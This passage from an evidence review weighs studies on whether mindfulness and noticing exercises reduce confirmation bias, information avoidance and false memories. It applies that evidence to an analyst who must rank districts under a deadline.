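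The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The groups differed significantly in all three experiments when Hopthrow and colleagues adjusted for students' views on nuclear power, but only in the second without that adjustment. In the third experiment, much of the difference came from the students who counted arrows. Those who ate raisins mindfully did not differ significantly from those who simply ate them, whichever paragraph they read. As with considering the opposite, the mindfulness exercise may just have moved answers towards the middle of the scale.

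### Noticing three new things

In 2021 Philip Maymin and Ellen Langer reported that a very short online exercise made people less biased on 19 of 22 questions covering biases from overconfidence to loss aversion. In the main part of the exercise, people had to look around and list three things they had never noticed before. Thirty-two people did the full exercise, 39 did a weaker version and 38 did neither.

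Maymin and Langer counted the questions on which the first group did better than everyone else, rather than testing whether the groups' average scores differed. They calculated that tossing 22 coins would give such a lopsided result about once in 2,300 attempts. This calculation treats the questions as independent, but the same people answered all 22. If the first group happened to include a few more careful thinkers, it would probably do better on many questions at once.

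Thiedmann and colleagues reanalysed the original data with standard tests and ran two larger randomised experiments with German-speaking volunteers. They preregistered both experiments but later changed some details of the analysis. The first used only the instruction to notice three new things, and the second used the whole exercise, which also included comparing pictures and looking at an optical illusion. The control groups went straight to the questions.

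| Data | People compared | Correct after the exercise | Correct without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maymin and Langer | 70 | 57% | 51% | .14 |
| First replication | 479 | 43% | 44% | .70 |
| Second replication | 299 | 45% | 47% | .17 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and in both replications people who had not done the exercise did slightly better. The first replication was precise enough to rule out an average benefit of even one extra correct answer out of 11, but the second was not. Participants in the second also scored no higher on Langer's mindfulness questionnaire after the exercise, so it may not have made them mindful.

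The replications had flaws. In the first, Thiedmann and colleagues told everyone to answer "intuitively", which may have discouraged careful thought. In the second, they accidentally put the noticing task at the start of the exercise instead of the end. Neither replication included the one question in the original set that concerned confirmation bias, a card puzzle about testing a rule. Even with these flaws, the replications leave little reason to expect that listing three unfamiliar objects on a desk will help an analyst reason better about an epidemic.

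Thiedmann and colleagues also found that people who described themselves as more mindful in the meditative sense did slightly better on the bias questions, but people who meditated more often did slightly worse. These are only correlations, and the first disappeared once the researchers controlled for rational thinking style and tendency to reflect.

### Choosing and avoiding information

The analyst's main problem is deciding which information to look for. *Staying in the Filter Bubble* (Muchow and Kleyman, 2020) describes an experiment that assigned people to a mindfulness exercise or a control condition, then had them choose articles that supported or opposed their attitudes. Confirmation bias was higher after the mindfulness exercise than after the control condition.

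People who practise accepting their thoughts without judgement may also become more comfortable with their existing opinions, but this is speculation. Muchow and Kleyman presented the result as a conference poster, and their abstract gives no sample size or figures, so it is too little evidence to conclude that mindfulness makes selective exposure worse. But they did measure selective exposure, unlike the more encouraging studies of sunk costs and essay writers.

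A longer course produced a more hopeful result on a related problem, avoiding information that might cause worry or regret. For *Mindfulness reduces information avoidance*, Ash, Sgroi and colleagues (2023) recruited 261 people in the UK who did not already meditate. For 14 days, half followed a daily 15-minute guided meditation, and the other half listened to relaxing music introduced by the same instructor. Before and after the course, participants said how willing they would be to receive unwelcome information in 13 imaginary situations.

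Among the 226 people in the final analysis, those who had meditated were more willing to receive the information, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060, or .084 after adjusting for age, income and similar characteristics). The difference came from questions about money and personal matters, not those about health.

Becoming more willing to hear bad news might help an analyst who avoids asking about a silent district for fear of having to redo the ranking. But it is easier to say that one would want bad news than to ask for it an hour before a deadline. Willingness to hear bad news also doesn't guarantee a balanced search, because the news could be that district A is even worse off than the analyst thought, which would support the analyst's existing view.

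Ash and colleagues also cite two earlier papers, by Yonas Alem and colleagues and by Noone and Hogan, that found no effect of mindfulness on a range of decisions. Ash and colleagues point to problems with the comparison groups in those studies. This concern is reasonable, but poor comparison groups can create apparent benefits as well as hide real ones.

### False memories

Meditation could also make some judgements worse. In *Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation* (Wilson, Mickes and colleagues, 2015), 153 students either focused on their breathing or let their minds wander for 15 minutes. They then saw 15 words related to rubbish, such as "garbage" and "landfill", but not the word "trash". When they wrote down the words they remembered, 39% of those who had meditated included "trash", compared with 20% of the others.

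A second experiment, with 140 students and more lists, found a smaller difference. Students falsely recalled 34% of the missing words after meditation and 26% after mind wandering. In a third, 215 students were worse after meditating than before at telling words they had seen from closely related ones. But everyone in that experiment meditated, so they may just have been tired or confused by the 100 words they had already studied.

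Wilson and colleagues suggest that people normally recognise an idea as their own partly because they remember the mental work that produced it. If meditation discourages that work, people find it harder to tell their own thoughts from things they have read. An analyst might then remember a guess about district B as a figure from a report. The experiments used word lists, however, and analysts can go back to their files.

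Later results conflict. In a preregistered experiment with 287 participants, described in *Exploring the Impact of Mindfulness on False-Memory Susceptibility*, Sherman and Grange (2020) found no change in false memories after meditation. They compared meditation with both mind wandering and a join-the-dots puzzle because they doubted that mind wandering was a suitable control. In *Mindfulness and false memories*, Ayache, Abichou and colleagues (2021) also found no increase for scenes in a virtual environment. *The Influence of Focused Attention and Open Monitoring Mindfulness Meditation States* reports results that disagree with these findings and cites a study in which false memories decreased. The risk is therefore uncertain, and warning analysts against meditating would be premature.

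### Before a deadline

The analyst has an hour left, and a 15-minute meditation would take a quarter of it. The evidence that meditation would lead to a fairer search is too weak to justify this. The analyst could use the same 15 minutes to look up B's reporting rate and call a clinic, which would at least provide information about the district in doubt. Listing three new things takes much less time, but the replications give no reason to expect a benefit.

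The analyst could adapt Langer's idea by looking for something new in the data, such as by listing three differences between two colleagues' files. This would be closer to a checklist than to the exercise Maymin and Langer tested, and any benefit would probably come from comparing the files rather than from a general state of mind.

Analysts can take a mindfulness course lasting weeks between emergencies. The two weeks of daily sessions that Ash and colleagues tested would take three and a half hours in total. The course might make people slightly more willing to face unwelcome information, but they measured this the day after it ended, using imaginary situations. An organisation that wants fairer rankings has better evidence for spending those hours on training with practice and feedback, though that is also untested under a deadline.

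An organisation may also want to offer such a course to relieve the stress of crisis work, whether or not it improves decisions. In the experiment by Ash and colleagues, however, stress fell by the same amount in the music group as in the meditation group. The experiment also had no untreated group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

The equal fall in stress also suggests that stress relief does not explain the difference in information avoidance. Ash and colleagues suggest that meditation helped people not to react to distressing thoughts, and meditators scored higher on questions about this (p = .041). If they are right, a calmer analyst would not necessarily search more fairly. To find out whether its course improved judgement, an organisation would need to check which reports people requested as well as ask how stressed they felt.
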